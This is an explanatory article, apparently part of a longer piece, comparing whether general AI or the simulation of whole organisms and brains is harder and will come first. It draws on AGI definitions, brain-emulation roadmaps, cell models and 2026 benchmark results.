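# General AI and the Simulation of Whole Organisms: Which Is Harder, and Which Comes First

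## The two goals and what "harder" means

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is the goal of building a machine that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Organism simulation is the goal of writing a program that computes how the state of a whole living thing changes over time, at a stated level of detail. Researchers have pursued both for more than half a century, and they disagree about which is harder and which will come first, partly because each name covers a wide range of targets. General AI can mean a machine that matches a typical worker or one that beats the best specialist in every field, and a simulated organism might be a bacterium with 493 genes or a human being.

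### Origins

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wrote the founding document of AI research, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August. They asked for ten people and two months in the summer of 1956 to work from the conjecture that people can in principle describe any feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The computers of the day, they accepted, might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

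The name "AGI" came later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wanted systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed" and in reasoning with general knowledge. The later definitions below leave out complexity, though some people still believe no machine will reach AGI without it.

On the biological side, Francis Crick, who had worked out the structure of DNA with James Watson, circulated a short paper in late 1967 and published it six years later. Crick (1973) argued in *Project K* that biologists should concentrate on one bacterium, probably the K12 strain of *Escherichia coli*, until they had its "complete solution", with a central laboratory to supply mutants and large batches of cells. He meant complete "in the intellectual sense", so that nothing would remain that further experiment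 could not easily explain with established facts and ideas. He did not expect anyone to determine the sequence and shape of every one of several thousand proteins. In one respect, a running model requires more than the explanation Crick wanted, because a program needs a number for every rate, including those an explanation can leave vague.

Crick set multicellular organisms aside. He also passed over the mycoplasmas (he called them pleuropneumonia-like organisms), which are small but, he thought, difficult to handle. The minimal cell JCVI-syn3A, which is popular with modellers today, descends from a mycoplasma.

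### What counts as general AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition, arguing that a test limited to humans and to cognition, which leaves out locomotion, is not general. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they measure this with the kinds of test batteries that psychologists use on people.

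Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose to compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Even within this framework, the standard for general AI can vary widely, from beating the median person on all ten faculties to reaching the 99th percentile on all ten.

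*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collects eight definitions of AGI and concludes that it is "a family of related concepts". Language models drafted most of the text of this RAND report, and researchers checked it. At the lower end, AGI is a system that does most economically valuable work at human level. A more demanding definition requires a system to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Another is based on consequences instead of abilities, and requires a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. The definition used here, "nearly all the cognitive work that people do", falls somewhere in the middle.

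A predicted date for AGI means little without the exact survey question, because wording alone can move the date by decades. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asks about both "high-level machine intelligence", which can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply. In the December 2024 survey round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and on full automation of labor by 2098. But a machine that does every task better than a worker could presumably do any worker's job, so the two dates should be close together. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which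 would explain some delay, but the AI Impacts definition covers only what "could be built". The survey's own researchers say the reason for the gap is unclear.

### What counts as simulating an organism

The targets here differ in which organism is simulated and in how much detail. The table gives rough sizes. A single protein is not an organism, but it is the smallest item on the list whose behaviour people try to compute, and much of the argument about shortcuts depends on it.

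The figures for the two bacteria come from Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*. The worm's neuron count and the storage figures come from Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The volume of a human cell comes from *Quantitative Aspects of the Human Cell Proteome*, and the number of cells in a person from *Cell Type Populations for 3D Anatomical Structures of the Human Reference Atlas*. The mouse's cell count is an estimate, scaled down from the human count by body mass. *The human cell count and size distribution* supports this scaling, since a cell of a given type is about the same size in a mouse as in an elephant. The rest are round textbook values, and the gene counts for animals include only protein-coding genes.

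| Target | Genes | Cells | Neurons | Another measure of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One protein | 1 | – | – | often a few hundred amino acids |
| JCVI-syn3A (minimal bacterium) | 493 | 1 | – | 0.4–0.5 micrometres across |
| *E. coli* | 4,637 | 1 | – | about ten times the size of JCVI-syn3A |
| One human cell | about 20,000 | 1 | – | 2,000–4,000 cubic micrometres |
| *C. elegans* (worm) | about 20,000 | about 1,000 | about 300 | 1 mm long; 4–12 terabytes to image the body |
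| Fruit fly | about 14,000 | hundreds of thousands at least | about 140,000 in the brain | about 3 mm long |
| Mouse | over 20,000 | about 10 billion | about 70 million in the brain | about 1 exabyte to image the brain |
| Human | about 20,000 | 27–37 trillion | about 86 billion in the brain | 2–2.8 zettabytes to image the brain |

(An exabyte is a million terabytes and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes. The storage figures assume images fine enough to show details of 10 nanometres.)

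Outside bacteria, gene count is a poor guide to how hard an organism is to simulate, because a worm has about as many genes as a person. Cell volume is a better guide. Thornburg and colleagues modelled a JCVI-syn3A cell 400 nanometres across, containing over 77,000 protein molecules. A typical human cell with a nucleus has some 60,000 to 120,000 times that volume, so if protein content scales roughly with volume, it holds several billion protein molecules. Cell counts can overstate the difficulty. About 90% of the cells in a human body have no nucleus, most of them red blood cells and platelets, and a modeller might be able to treat those quite simply.

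A brain is only part of an organism. Neurons make up about 0.3% of the cells in a human body, and even in the worm, where they are nearly a third, only about half of them are in the head. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" when it includes at least 90% of the original's neurons, and they leave open whether a faithful model needs the body too. This matters for the comparison with AI because a working emulation of one human brain would presumably count as general AI by most of the definitions above, even with the liver and the immune system unsimulated. A perfect simulation of *E. coli* would simulate a whole organism without producing general AI, because the bacterium cannot think.

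Cell models also differ in how much detail they include. A model could track every atom, or it could track molecules, treating a protein as a particle with no atoms inside it. Thornburg and colleagues take the second approach, with 7,765 kinds of molecule and intermediate and over 7,200 reactions. Their spatial version gives each large molecule a position, and molecules must drift together before they react. Their "well-stirred" version tracks only the number of each molecule, as if the cell's contents were evenly mixed. Coarser models record only how active each gene is. People call all of these "cell models", but success at one level of detail does not imply success at a finer one.

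### Simulation, emulation and prediction

A simulation, in the usual scientific sense, steps a model forward through time. An emulation is a simulation that gives the right outputs because it reproduces the original's internal causes, at the level of detail the modeller has chosen. A prediction only has to give the answer, so even an accurate one need not involve a simulation. A program can predict the folded shape of a protein without following the chain as it folds, or predict which genes a drug will switch on without computing the states in between. Such predictions may be all a drug company wants.

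Zanichelli and colleagues use "simulation" more narrowly than this, to mean a model that matches outputs without necessarily sharing their causes. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, because the diary contains too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation of that brain would either find the memory or report that there was none.

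People judge the two goals by different standards. For general AI, Burnell and colleagues score what a system can accomplish, regardless of how it does so, and a system may exceed the human sample. A simulation is judged by how closely it matches the original organism, so it cannot do better than the original. If a model bacterium divides on time but burns its energy in the wrong reactions, the model is wrong.

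This gives the AI builder more freedom, but the simulator can check the model against measurements of the original organism, which show where the model fails and often by how much. The simulator still has to decide which original to match. Genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses (the contacts between neurons), and the first worm connectome (a map of the neurons and their connections) was a composite of several animals, including a larva and a male.

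### Emergence

Much of the argument over these goals appeals to emergence, meaning behaviour of a whole that is not evident from its parts taken singly. The lifetimes of messenger RNA in the minimal cell are a small example. Cells copy genes into these short-lived molecules, which carry the instructions for making proteins, and molecular machines then break them down. In their spatial model, Thornburg and colleagues did not set how long each molecule should last. Each one drifts until it meets a machine that breaks it down, which takes longer for longer molecules. The simulation produced a range of half-lives, with an average in reasonable agreement with the two minutes measured in a related bacterium and a tail extending to 15 minutes. It computed this range from the reaction rates, although no single rate contains it. Emergence therefore does not by itself put a behaviour beyond simulation.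 Whether some behaviours can be obtained only by running every step is a separate question.

### Four senses of "harder"

People who call one goal harder than the other may mean that it needs more knowledge that nobody yet has. The Dartmouth proposers made this complaint about programming. In biology, the gap can be partly counted. The functions of 87 of JCVI-syn3A's 452 protein-coding genes are unclear, as are those of 1,780 of the 4,637 genes in *E. coli*, the organism that Crick hoped to understand completely. The gap is harder to measure for brains. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation must include.

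People who call whole-organism simulation harder may mean that it needs more data. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution. The best attempts reached about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm. General AI also needs data, for training and for comparison with people, but it does not require measuring every synapse in an animal.

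"Harder" may also mean needing more computation. The spatial model of the minimal cell took 8 to 10 hours on one graphics processor to simulate 20 minutes of the cell's life, which is 24 to 30 times slower than the cell itself. Simulating a brain can take less computation than one might guess if the model neurons are simple enough. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain with simplified neurons would need about 10<sup>14</sup> arithmetic operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single modern processor can perform that many operations but doesn't have that much memory.

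The remaining sense of "harder" is needing more years and money. The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would still cost about $7 billion to map, and probably more, because mammalian neurons are large and tangled and people must correct the computer's tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues guess that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. With so few people working on it, brain emulation might arrive late without being especially hard, so which goal is harder and which comes later are separate questions.

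The same task can be easy in one of these senses and hard in another. Simulating the worm takes very little computation by modern standards, and its wiring diagram has been available since 1986, but modellers still lack the measurements to say how its neurons behave. Whether someone calls the worm easy therefore depends on whether they are thinking mainly of computation or of data.

Three views recur in the debate. The first is that general AI is easier and will come first, because its builders can use any mechanism that works and ignore most of biology. The second is that copying an organism is easier than designing a mind, because evolution has already produced a working design, which researchers can copy from measurements without having to understand it as a designer would. The third is that general AI needs the complexity of a living thing, so building it will first require reproducing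 much of what makes organisms hard to simulate.

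## The view that general AI is easier and will come first

People who think general AI is easier and will come first argue that its builders can use any mechanism that works. If nature's way of producing intelligence is needlessly complicated, they can leave out the complications, while someone simulating an organism has to reproduce them. Some people who hold this view also expect AI to build the simulations.

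### The aeroplane and the bird

The usual precedent is the aeroplane. For a long time, people who wanted to fly tried to imitate birds, including the flapping. In a talk on AI, Ford (2019) says the Wright brothers asked instead about lift, stability and how a craft turns. A machine passes the Turing Test if a person conversing with it by text cannot tell it from a human, and Ford thinks this test misled AI researchers much as feathers had misled early aviators. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes also rejects imitating a human as a goal for the field. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), neuroscientists who work with computer models accept that artificial neural networks lose the brain's variety of neurons and much of its complexity, but still find the comparison useful.

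Kokotajlo gives a more careful version in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). People often cite the brain's complexity as a reason to think that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, is far off. Kokotajlo replies that evolution would have made brains complicated even if a simpler design could work. If a simple network with ten times as many neurons could match human abilities, evolution still would not have favored it, because a brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and make birth even harder. Evolution also could not easily have given children ten times as long to learn, since a longer childhood means more chances of being eaten. But it had millions of generations to produce instincts and special-purpose circuits that gave a smaller brain the same abilities. Kokotajlo suggests that much of this machinery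 may not contribute to ability at all, and may instead exist to make people want things that lead to reproduction.

Let C be the observation that the brain is complicated, and let S be the hypothesis that a simple design would be enough for AI. By Bayes' rule, observing C multiplies the odds on S by P(C | S) / P(C | not S). Kokotajlo thinks both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is too, and the brain's complexity should barely change the odds on S.

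This shows that one common reason for doubting that a simple design exists is weak, but not that there is one. An opponent can still argue from a particular feature of the brain, but has to show both that AI needs the feature and that engineers will not get it soon. Kokotajlo gives the example that people learn from far less data than neural networks do. The best argument he can make from this is that a slow learner could not run a company, because the world would change before it had enough experience, and that decades of research had not closed the gap. He is not convinced, partly because someone in 1895 could have argued in the same way that flying machines needed a bird's energy efficiency, which they did not.

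Kokotajlo also has some evidence on timing. He guessed that flight had been held back by engines' power per unit of weight, and a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for historical engines. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure. Kokotajlo concludes that the Wrights' insights determined who flew first but didn't change the decade in which it happened. By analogy, general AI might follow soon after networks match the brain in size and length of training. This is a single case, and the engine records have gaps. Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence and would like a survey of other attempts to engineer something that already exists in nature.

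The roboticist Rodney Brooks reads the same history differently. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, he says earlier experimenters seemed to have enough engine power but lacked a way to control the craft in the air, which the Wrights worked out. If he is right, bigger networks might not be enough for AI either. Kokotajlo answers that an engine a hundred times stronger would have let people fly with very crude designs, so extra power makes missing ideas easier to find or do without. Brooks thinks AI is missing "at least a hundred" things comparable to flight control, but he was writing in 2018, before large language models were in wide use, and the number is an impression, not a count.

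Brooks also points out that the Wrights did learn from birds, and that aeroplanes still don't let anyone fly up from the ground and perch in a tall tree. Engineers got fast long-distance transport, which is only part of what birds can do. This is a problem for anyone who thinks general AI must match people at everything, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that general AI will come first. More than a century after the first aeroplanes, nobody has a comprehensive theory of flapping flight, according to a history of flapping aircraft that Kokotajlo quotes.

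### Building and understanding

Valentino Braitenberg, who studied small nervous systems and designed artificial ones, had a rule for cases like this, which he called "downhill synthesis and uphill analysis". It is usually easier to build a circuit that behaves in a certain way than to work out how an existing circuit does it. One simple example in his 1984 book *Vehicles* is a cart with a light sensor and a motor on each side, where more light makes a motor run faster. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the cart turns away from a lamp, and if the wires cross, it turns towards the lamp. The builder needs only two wires, but someone who sees only the cart's path has to choose between many possible mechanisms.

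Hans Moravec, another roboticist, applied the rule to brains in an essay for the website Edge. He thought computers might simulate entire animal nervous systems within decades, including their hormones and changing connections, and that neurobiologists would learn a lot from this. But he did not expect simulation to "win the race" to human-level intelligence. He argued that researchers would understand too little of what they had copied to improve it, that computing in such fine detail would be expensive, and that the work would raise ethical problems as the simulations approached human scale.

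Moravec preferred to let commercial robots improve in stages, with the market selecting among them roughly as evolution selects among animals. He admitted that nobody knew how hard it would be to simulate a mind or to program one from conscious reasoning. Today's leading AI systems came from neither commercial robots nor simulated brains, so his doubts about brain simulation have so far proved more accurate than his expectations for robots.

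In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, distinguishes what a circuit does from how it does it. He uses this distinction to explain why the gap between building and understanding might be so wide. One of his examples is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reprogrammable chip in 1996. It used only 37 logic gates, and it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips because it relied on electrical side effects that engineers normally try to avoid.

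His other main example is a cluster of about thirty neurons in crabs and lobsters. Researchers have its wiring diagram and have studied it for decades, and they still cannot fully explain how it works. What it does is produce a rhythm, and Byrnes can get a rhythm from one line of Python. (He took this example from *The Idea of the Brain*, by the science historian Matthew Cobb, and says he did not check the research behind it.)

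Byrnes thinks the same holds for most of what makes people intelligent. The neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, learns patterns, builds a model that predicts what will happen, and uses it to choose actions that bring rewards. A designer who understood that procedure could write a program to do the same, without mapping the connections that learning has formed in a particular brain. Byrnes is less confident about older regions such as the brainstem. An instinct there might help in 500 situations and do harm in 499 others, in which case its purpose would have no simple description.

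He concludes that the main principles of human intelligence should be much easier to understand than the nervous system of a worm with 100 neurons. Any detail of the worm's neurons could be an accident or could help the worm through some event that happens once in five generations, and researchers have no good way to tell which. Human intelligence, by contrast, is a set of known abilities, such as holding a conversation and inventing things.

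A reader objected that Byrnes was applying different standards to people and worms, and Byrnes more or less agrees in a clarification. He thinks researchers can explain how a worm produces some particular behaviour, and doubts only that they can explain everything its nervous system does to help it survive and reproduce. So he is comparing a partial account of people with a complete account of worms. This is a lopsided comparison of the two species, but it fits the two goals well, because general AI requires only the listed abilities, while a faithful simulation must also get the rest right.

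Byrnes describes his optimism about how soon this will lead to AI as a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling", and he acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect the brain to take centuries to understand. He doubts that copying a brain would avoid the need to understand it. He suspects that even a scan of every neuron and synapse would miss enough of how the circuits work that the copy would not have the same personality.

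### Training and data

Byrnes expected researchers to work out the brain's algorithm and write it as a program. Training lets AI builders avoid much of that work. A language model starts as a very large set of random numbers, its parameters θ. Engineers give it text and have it assign a probability to every possible next word. The loss, L(θ), is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, so a good guess gives a small loss. A computer then calculates how the loss would change with each parameter and moves all of them a small step in the direction that reduces it:

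θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the list of those rates of change and η sets the size of the step. After a huge number of steps, the model can translate text or write programs, although nobody has specified how to do either.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has worked in both biology and neuroscience. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he writes that a simple objective and a lot of data can produce extremely complex behaviour. He takes this as a high-level explanation of how intelligence works and why it evolved so easily, and thinks it should change how people study the brain. By his own account, the average neuroscientist does not share this view, and not everyone in AI does either. Training a network also postpones what Braitenberg called uphill analysis. Researchers who want to know how a trained network works have to take it apart much as they would a brain, although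 experiments on it are far easier.

The other advantage is data. People have already written enormous amounts of text, so AI builders start with a record of human thinking that nobody had to collect in a laboratory. Code is especially useful because a computer can run it and check the result. Biologists have to get their data from experiments, and Amodei complains more about its quality than its quantity. When he measured proteins in bulk, the results did not show which type of cell a protein came from, where in the cell it was, or what stage of life the cell was in.

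In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis says a problem suits current AI methods if it has an enormous number of possible answers, enough data to learn from or a simulator that can generate more, and a clear objective. The board game Go meets all three conditions. It has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, its rules serve as a simulator, and the objective is to win. Much of programming meets them too. Data on living cells are scarce, and biologists are still trying to build the simulator that could supply more. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, learned from about 150,000 measured structures, which took biologists decades to collect and which Hassabis calls "just about enough".

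### AI as the builder of simulations

If general AI comes first, it might build the simulations itself. Hassabis has had a plan of this kind since he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. The University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI* (2025) reports a talk in which he described the company's original mission as solving AI first and then using it "to solve everything else".

He told Manyika that the next step in biology, after predicting how molecules interact in pairs, might be to model a pathway, a chain of interactions among many molecules. After that could come a yeast cell, which is a whole organism, then a component of a more complex cell, and eventually a whole complex organism. He wants a simulated cell realistic enough to replace most exploratory experiments, so that laboratories would mainly check results.

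This plan does not require general AI to come first. AlphaFold, a specialised program, has already taken the first step. Other specialised programs might take several more before any system can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do.

Amodei's proposal depends on very capable AI. He assumes millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He describes it as a "virtual biologist" that would design experiments, direct robots or human staff to run them, and invent new ways to measure things. He guesses that it could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He reasons that most progress comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new technique, and that more talent would produce such discoveries at least ten times as often. He cites the gene-editing tool CRISPR as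 an example. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes.

Amodei also lists what would hold such an AI back, and his list is the best argument against expecting simulations to follow quickly:

- **Slow experiments.** Cells can take days or weeks to grow, animal studies take months or more, and studies in people often take years. Some experiments also depend on the results of earlier ones. Amodei is therefore very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in a single year.
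- **Missing data.** A brilliant scientist without the right measurements cannot choose between theories. Amodei compares this to particle physicists, who have plenty of theories and too little data from accelerators.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so that tiny differences grow until prediction fails, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can today. In metabolism, it is hard to isolate the effect of any one part.

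Amodei also mentions laws and social institutions, and the limits of physics. All of these slow AI research too, but the first three matter much less there, because most AI experiments run on computers and researchers can record every number inside the model. Amodei expects very capable AI to find ways around some of the limits over time, for instance by developing cell experiments that replace animal ones. But he thinks that capturing a human brain in software, though almost certainly possible in principle, would probably take longer than his 5 to 10 years even with such AI. He and Hassabis both run companies that sell AI, which is a reason to treat their optimism with some caution, but less of a reason to doubt the obstacles they admit to.

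*AI Scientists for Building Virtual-Cell Models* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CellForge, an AI system that already does a small part of the job. CellForge is a team of language-model agents that designs models of how cells respond to perturbations, which are deliberate changes such as switching off a gene or adding a drug. The agents first examine the data, rerun existing methods for comparison and set the test that will be used for every model. Agents with different specialities, such as cell biology and deep learning, then propose designs and review each other's, while a critic agent acts as editor.

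After each round, a proposal's new score is 0.3 times its old score, plus 0.4 times the critic's rating, plus 0.3 times the average rating from the other agents. The discussion ends when every proposal scores at least 0.8 and all the scores are within 0.03 of each other, or after 20 rounds. A coding agent then writes a program for the winning design, runs it and fixes the errors.

On six datasets, CellForge's models were competitive with existing methods, though not always better. For drug responses, CellForge's model came second to one that people had designed for the purpose. Tang and colleagues report three successful runs per dataset, after replacing runs that failed. People checked the research plans and the code before anything ran. Nobody has yet tested the predictions in new laboratory experiments. The models also predict only a cell's state after a change, so they are not simulations.

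Tang and colleagues say that the effort of designing models has replaced data and computing power as the bottleneck in this kind of modelling. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, which applies Amodei's list to the cell, calls for faster experiments and better datasets. CellForge's own results seem to fit the Asimov Press view better. CellForge removes most of the design effort, but its models perform about as well as human-designed ones, so something else is probably limiting accuracy. It could still save researchers months of work.

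### General AI in late 2026

Four results from 2026 give a rough idea of how far general AI has come. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put this figure at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR could not be more precise because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which are mostly about software.

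ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

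Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The best score in July 2025 was about 5%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch has since corrected many of the problems and the top tier now has 43 problems instead of 50.

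*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reports a fourth, less favorable result. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases. The test covered only two papers, and stronger models have come out since.

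None of this settles whether any system is AGI. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed in September that Astra qualifies. Hassabis, in his conversation with Manyika earlier in the year, said that the systems of the time were not close to AGI because they were inconsistent and could not come up with important new questions. He proposed training a system only on knowledge from before 1910 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Almost no person could pass that test, so it seems too strict if AGI is defined as doing "nearly all the cognitive work that people do". But the four results above cover only mathematics, puzzles and computing, which is too little to show that a system meets even this looser definition.

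### Whether intelligence is a clear enough target

This uncertainty leads to an objection to the aeroplane argument. The Wrights could tell whether their machine was flying, but AI researchers cannot agree on what would count as general intelligence, a question Brooks calls "murky". If nobody can define the goal, the fact that engineers once achieved a much clearer one may be only weak evidence about general AI.

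Byrnes would reply that a list of abilities is a sufficient target. The way AI systems are trained gives him some support. Engineers need only a measure to improve, and success at predicting the next word has proved a productive one, although hardly anyone would define intelligence that way. But the measure can improve without the ability people wanted improving too. Astra received two different scores on the same puzzles, which shows how much a result can depend on the set-up.

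The target for flight was also less clear than it looks in hindsight, because "flight" could mean several things, which engineers achieved at very different times. Late in the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin declared heavier-than-air flight impossible. Brooks notes that he cannot have meant this literally, since he knew that birds fly. If Kelvin meant flight under a person's own muscle power, he was roughly right for another sixty years.

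The same may well be true of general AI. Brooks tries to make the target concrete with two jobs. In one, a robot looks after an old man at home for years, helps him in and out of bed, and decides when to keep his secrets from his children. In the other, a planner with no body has to design a hospital's dialysis ward as if nobody had ever built one. Both jobs demand a lot of judgement, but a system could do all of the planner's work without being able to lift anyone out of bed.

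## The view that copying an organism is easier than designing a mind

Someone who copies a human brain does not have to define general intelligence first, because the original already has it. People who hold this view say that a copy needs a detailed scan, accurate models of the parts and enough computing power, but no theory of how the parts produce a mind.

The Lifeboat Foundation's *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?* (WBE is short for whole brain emulation) calls copying something without understanding how it works "blind replication". A person who found an unfamiliar machine could reproduce it by copying the arrangement of its parts, but could not reliably improve it, because they would not know how changing one part would affect the others. Even an unimproved copy of a human brain, however, should be able to do the thinking that the original could.

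### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) give the most detailed version of the argument in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap they wrote after a workshop at Oxford in May 2007. They thought that emulation had a well-defined goal that people might reach by extending existing technology, but that nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success.

A machine first cuts a dead brain into thin slices and images them. In 2008 only electron microscopes seemed able to show synapses in enough detail, but they revealed little of the brain's chemistry. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, identifies its type, finds its synapses and estimates the model's parameters, such as the strength of each synapse. Finally, a computer runs the model with a simulated body and surroundings. The scan would miss the brain's ongoing activity, so the copy would probably lose its most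 recent memories. Sandberg and Bostrom do not expect it to lose its identity, because people have recovered from comas, and from near-drownings in cold water during which brain activity stopped.

They also give a definition that shows what a copier needs to know. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A program has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain if, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states, F is also the same as f, the rule that carries each part of the brain from one moment to the next. So someone copying a brain has to know f, but not why f produces intelligence.

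If the brain is chaotic, no program can meet even the weaker condition for long, and a network of just three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would diverge from the original, but only in ways that the original itself might have behaved.

This view depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that above some level of detail, individual events at finer levels no longer matter. Computers have this property, since a program can emulate an old machine's logic without simulating the currents in its circuits, but turbulent fluids do not. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no such level.

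They list eleven candidate levels, adapted from a scheme by John Fiala, who attended the workshop. The table gives their estimates for running a human brain in real time at eight of them. The two coarsest levels treat whole brain regions or mental functions as units, and the finest includes quantum effects.

| Level | What the model adds at this level | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
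|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 4 | the firing of each neuron and the changing state of its synapses | 8,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 5 | voltages, currents and ion channels (pores in the membrane) in small segments of each neuron | 10,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 6 | concentrations of small molecules, including those that carry signals | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
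| 7 | concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 8 | the states of protein complexes | 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 9 | where in the cell those complexes are | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 10 | individual molecules | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> |

In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two hoped a coarser level would do, and two thought at least the first emulations might need level 8 or 9.

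The lower levels of the table require less knowledge of what the brain computes but more computing power. A modeller who treats a brain region as one unit has to know what the region computes, which is close to the problem that AI builders face. A modeller who tracks every molecule needs to know little beyond physics and chemistry, but needs 10<sup>25</sup> times as much computing power as one who models only firing neurons. The workshop's preferred levels rest on the assumption that biologists can learn how neurons work before anyone learns how minds work.

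### Hanson's order of events

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson starts from much the same plan. It requires fast, cheap computers, a scan fine enough to show which cells connect to which, and a model of how each kind of brain cell takes in signals, changes its state and sends signals out. Together, these should behave as the original brain did. An emulation, or "em", with eyes, ears, hands and a mouth could hold a conversation and do a job. Hanson thought cheap ems might arrive "within perhaps a century".

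Hanson's claim that ems would come first also depends on how long ordinary AI would take. In the blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he estimated that a typical branch of AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level if progress continued at past rates, and that most branches would take longer. He knew that recent demonstrations had convinced some people that this time was different, but he remembered earlier ones that were just as impressive for their day. He wrote that even if ems took many centuries, they would still arrive before ordinary human-level AI.

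The post is a response to people who thought ems would build ordinary AI within hours of being switched on. Hanson assumes the economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries of progress is twenty doublings. If ems arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain, and an em economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months. Very fast ems could experience a century or more per doubling, so the wait would feel to them like at least a thousand years.

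Hanson also doubted that researchers would learn much by looking inside an em. He guessed that being able to inspect brain circuits and experiment on them would speed up ordinary AI development by well under a factor of two, since even another programmer's tangled code is hard to read. This is consistent with his argument that people can copy a brain without understanding it, because having the copy would not by itself show them how it works.

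### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom write that brain emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", because people need theories to decide which data to collect and to tell whether a simulation is working. They expected this to require broad knowledge of how the brain's small parts behave, but far less than a full account of thought.

Steven Byrnes, whose case for understanding the brain's main principles appeared in the previous section, thinks this view badly underestimates the work involved. He would like to be wrong because he worries about AI safety, and a copy that nobody understood would be hard to turn into something more dangerous. He agrees with proponents of copying that the first step is a human connectome, and he expects that to be the slowest and most expensive part. He doubts the steps that follow would be as easy as they think, and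 he cites examples from biology that pose problems for copying.

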